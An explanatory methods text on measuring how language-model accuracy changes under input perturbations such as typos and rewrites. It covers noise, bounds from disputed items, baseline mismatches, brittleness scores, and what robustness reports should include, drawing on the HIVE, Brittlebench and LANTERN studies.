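Suppose the model in the invented test also changes its answer on 7.5% of questions when the text is unaltered. We would then expect about 11 changed answers among the 150 valid items, but there were 20. Noise alone would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time. So the perturbation probably changed some answers, although McNemar's test leaves it unclear whether it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

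Noise matters more when a tester looks only at questions that the model first answered correctly, because chance can then only turn right answers into wrong ones. Fragility and attack success rate are usually measured this way. In the invented test, a second run on the original questions would get about 7 or 8 of the 160 correct answers wrong, or 4.7%. The model got 14 of the 120 valid items it had first answered correctly wrong after the perturbation, or 11.7%. That is about 7 percentage points more than noise would explain.

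*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which is the variation between runs of the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from having a limited sample of questions. Running every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. Five runs of 200 questions are still a sample of 200 questions, so a margin of error that treats them as 1,000 separate questions will be too narrow.

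### The valid-only drop and its bounds

The drop on valid items is 8/150, or 5.3 points. This figure leaves out the 20 disputed items, some of which may be valid. The model broke four of them and fixed none, and its score on the other 16 didn't change. If $j$ of the four broken items and $u$ of the 16 unchanged ones are valid, the drop is

$$\frac{8+j}{150+j+u}$$

Each broken item that turns out to be valid raises the drop, and each unchanged one lowers it. The drop is therefore smallest when only the 16 unchanged items are valid (8/166, or 4.8 points) and largest when only the four broken ones are (12/154, or 7.8 points). Counting all 20 disputed items as valid gives 12/170, or 7.1 points, and excluding them all gives 5.3 points. Reporting only those two results would make the range too narrow.

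The true drop is probably not at either bound. It would be 7.8 only if every disputed item the model got wrong were valid and all the other disputed items were damaged. But the bounds are easy to calculate and don't require guessing which disputed items are valid.

In this test, the disputed items create less uncertainty than the limited sample size. The bounds are 3 points apart, while the sampling interval for the valid items is more than 11 points wide. To reduce the margin from 5.8 to 3 points, the tester would need about 560 valid items, or roughly 750 pairs if three-quarters are valid again. Until the sample is that large, paying more readers to settle the 20 disputed items would be a poor use of money.

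When readers have checked only a sample, the tester has to estimate the valid-only drop, using the weighted average given earlier for damaged and valid items.

### Recalculating clean accuracy on the items kept

The two accuracies must come from the same items. In the invented test, the model's original accuracy is 80% on the valid, damaged and disputed items alike, so using different items for the two accuracies would not change the calculated drop. In real tests, original accuracy is rarely the same across these groups, so this mistake could distort the result.

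Suppose the 150 valid questions had been harder, and the model had answered 105 of them correctly before perturbation and 97 after. Its accuracy would still have fallen by 5.3 points, from 70% to 64.7%. A tester who compared the 64.7% with the original 80% for all 200 questions would report a drop of 15.3 points. If the valid questions had been easier, with 135 correct answers before and 127 after, a tester who made the same mistake would report a gain of 4.7 points.

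Even with a recalculated baseline, the remaining questions may not be typical of the benchmark. A question full of numbers has more key words, so a random edit is more likely to damage it and readers are more likely to discard it. If the model's accuracy also falls more on such questions when they are edited without damage, the valid-only drop will be smaller than the drop would be if every question in the benchmark were edited without damage.

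One remedy is for the tester to apply new random edits of the same type to the original version of each damaged question until readers accept one, and to record the number of attempts. This keeps the benchmark's mix of questions, but the accepted edits will be milder than average. The decision to replace an edit must not depend on whether the model failed, because the tester would then be selecting edits by their effect on the model.

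### HIVE's filtered scores

Hu and colleagues published two scores for each edit, one on all items and one on the items that their judge model accepted. For the compressing rewrite, the relative loss of accuracy was 24.1% on all items and 14.9% on the accepted ones. If the 27% of questions that the judge rejected were originally about as hard as the rest, the models must have lost roughly half of their accuracy on them, as we would expect if the rewrite had damaged many of those questions.

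For most of the other edits, filtering made little difference. The loss from a conversational rewrite, for example, changed only from 7.4% to 7.0%.

One result doesn't fit Hu and colleagues' statement that filtering changed little except for the compressing rewrite. As a control, they moved the question in front of the facts it depends on, which should keep the meaning. This lowered accuracy by 3.0% before filtering and 23.3% after it. They don't explain the larger drop.

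The filter may have selected unusual items. The control covered only the three arithmetic benchmarks, where average accuracy fell by 2.0 points from 68.3%. A relative loss of 23.3% from that baseline would be about 16 points. Unless reordering improved accuracy on the rejected questions, the judge can have accepted only about an eighth of the reordered questions, although its instructions were to ignore differences in order.

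The baseline may also have been wrong. If the judge accepted mainly harder questions, accuracy on them might have fallen from 54% to 52.4%, a relative loss of 3%. Comparing 52.4% with the 68.3% for all questions would instead give a loss of 23.3%. A misprint is also possible. Knowing how many questions the judge accepted, and the accuracy on them before and after the text was altered, would probably show which explanation is right.

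The 14.9% should be treated with some caution until someone explains the control result, because both came from the same filter. The judge was also the model that wrote the compressed questions. Other testers should still copy the control by running their filter on an edit that can't change the meaning. If the loss changes a lot, they should find out which items the filter is removing.

### Checking failures by hand

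Hu and colleagues also read 20 GSM8K questions themselves that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in the original but not in the conversational rewrite. The judge had accepted all 20 rewrites, but three had changed the question's meaning. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

The model made no arithmetic mistakes in any of the 20. In 11, it dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing. One question says that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks and asks about two DVDs. Given the original, the model correctly applied the limit to each disc and got 1,509 remaining plays. The rewrite put the same fact in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied the limit to both discs together and got 509. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure of comprehension. That may well be right, but to confirm it we would need to know whether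 people given only the rewrite would answer 1,509.

The three damaged questions are 15% of the failures. The rate of damage among all the rewritten questions was probably lower, because a model is more likely to fail a damaged question.

Checking only failures is a quick way to learn what went wrong, but a bad way to correct a score. In the invented test, leaving the disputed items aside, a tester who read only the failures would remove the 13 damaged items among them but leave in the other 17. The net loss would then be 7 out of 167, or 4.2 points, instead of 5.3. Readers should therefore check successes as well, without knowing which items the model got right.

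### Separating brittleness from difficulty

The drop shows how the average moves but not how consistently a model answers the same question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured this with several perturbed versions of each question. They split the variance in a model's scores into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_i(\bar Y_i)+\text{mean}_i\big(\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big)$$

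Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\bar Y_i$ is the average of $Y_{ij}$ over the versions. The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second part is large when the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. The *brittleness score* is the second part's share of the total.

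If a model is tested on four versions each of two questions and correctly answers all four versions of the first but only two of the second, its overall accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.1875. The averages for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance due to difficulty is 0.0625. The variance within the questions is 0 and 0.25, which averages 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125/0.1875, or 67%. If the second question is the clinic question and the model failed only on the versions with "wxqk" and "8 doses", the entire score is due to damaged input.

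Brittleness made up about half of the variance for most of the open models tested and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the brittleness score also includes run-to-run noise, and they rightly call it an upper bound.

Noise could account for a large part of the score. If two runs disagree on a share $f$ of answers, noise contributes $f/2$ to the variance. The 7.5% disagreement in HIVE would contribute 0.0375, which is 20% of the total variance for a model with 75% accuracy. At that rate, most of a 25% score would be noise, though nobody has shown that Claude or GPT-5 is as noisy as HIVE's much smaller models.

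To check for damage, a judge model, GPT-5, compared 2,400 perturbed questions with their originals. The perturbations were typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words. The judge found only five questions in which the edit had changed or removed crucial information, so 99.8% passed. Three experts applied the same test to a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched the judge's 94% of the time. If the judge accepted nearly everything in that sample too, the experts must have rejected about 6%.

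The difference between 0.2% and 6% matters because typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 4.3 points on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Damage to 6% of the questions could in principle account for that whole drop, but not for all of GPT-5's 9.3-point drop. It would be better to base a correction on the experts' verdicts for typos alone than on the judge's.

The drop of about 21% that the paper highlights can't come from missing information, because the test only added five quotation marks to each end of the prompt. With that change, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. (The 21% comes from the paper's October 2026 revision; the version that *perturber* cites gave 12%.) Guessing would score about 25% on most of these benchmarks, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in a format the scorer could read. That would still be a weakness, but a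 different one from misunderstanding the question.

The headline figures also use only the edit that causes the largest drop in each group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the word-level drop of 6.5 points comes from inserting runs of spaces, while the average drop across all six word-level edits was 3.2 points. Adding more edits to a test can raise the largest drop but never lower it, so these figures are comparable only between tests that use the same edits.

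### When perturbed items become easier

A rewrite can also raise a score. When GPT-4o paraphrased the questions freely, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 46.7%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with paraphrase. The paraphrases may instead have been easier than the originals, either because GPT-4o uses more standard wording or because models do better on model-written text.

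If paraphrasing makes some questions easier and damages others, the two effects can cancel out, and a drop in accuracy near zero will look like robustness. Readers who check the paraphrases only for damage won't notice the questions that became easier. Paraphrases written by people would make a useful comparison, since they shouldn't share a language model's style.

Even typos sometimes appear to improve accuracy. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as typos increased, by up to 10.6% for one model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options, the small Gemma-2-2B scored higher with typos than without. Two other models improved slightly on MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions,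 showed no clear trend.

A small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of robustness when clean accuracy is close to chance. Kodavali and Singh describe Gemma-2-2B as resilient, but a simpler explanation is that a model of that size gets many MMLU-Pro questions right by guessing, and typos have little effect on the accuracy of guesses. Counts of broken and fixed items would help distinguish these explanations, because a guessing model should have many of both.

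Small gains may also depend on where the typos fell. When Kodavali and Singh generated three random versions of the perturbed data, the average standard deviations on MMLU were 0.47, 0.48 and 1.01. A change of about one point on a single version could easily disappear on another, especially on a smaller benchmark.

### What a report should state

- The type of edit, the dose, the protected words, and whether the figure is for one random version, an average or a worst case.
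- The number of pairs, with the original and perturbed accuracy on all items and on the valid items alone.
- The numbers of broken and fixed items, the result of a paired test, a 95% interval, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- The share of answers that changed when the tester scored the original items twice, and the number of runs per item.
- The numbers of valid, damaged and disputed items, who judged them, what the judges saw, and whether they knew which items the model had failed.
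- The lowest and highest drops that the disputed items allow.
- The original accuracy on the discarded items, so that readers can see whether they were unusually easy or hard.
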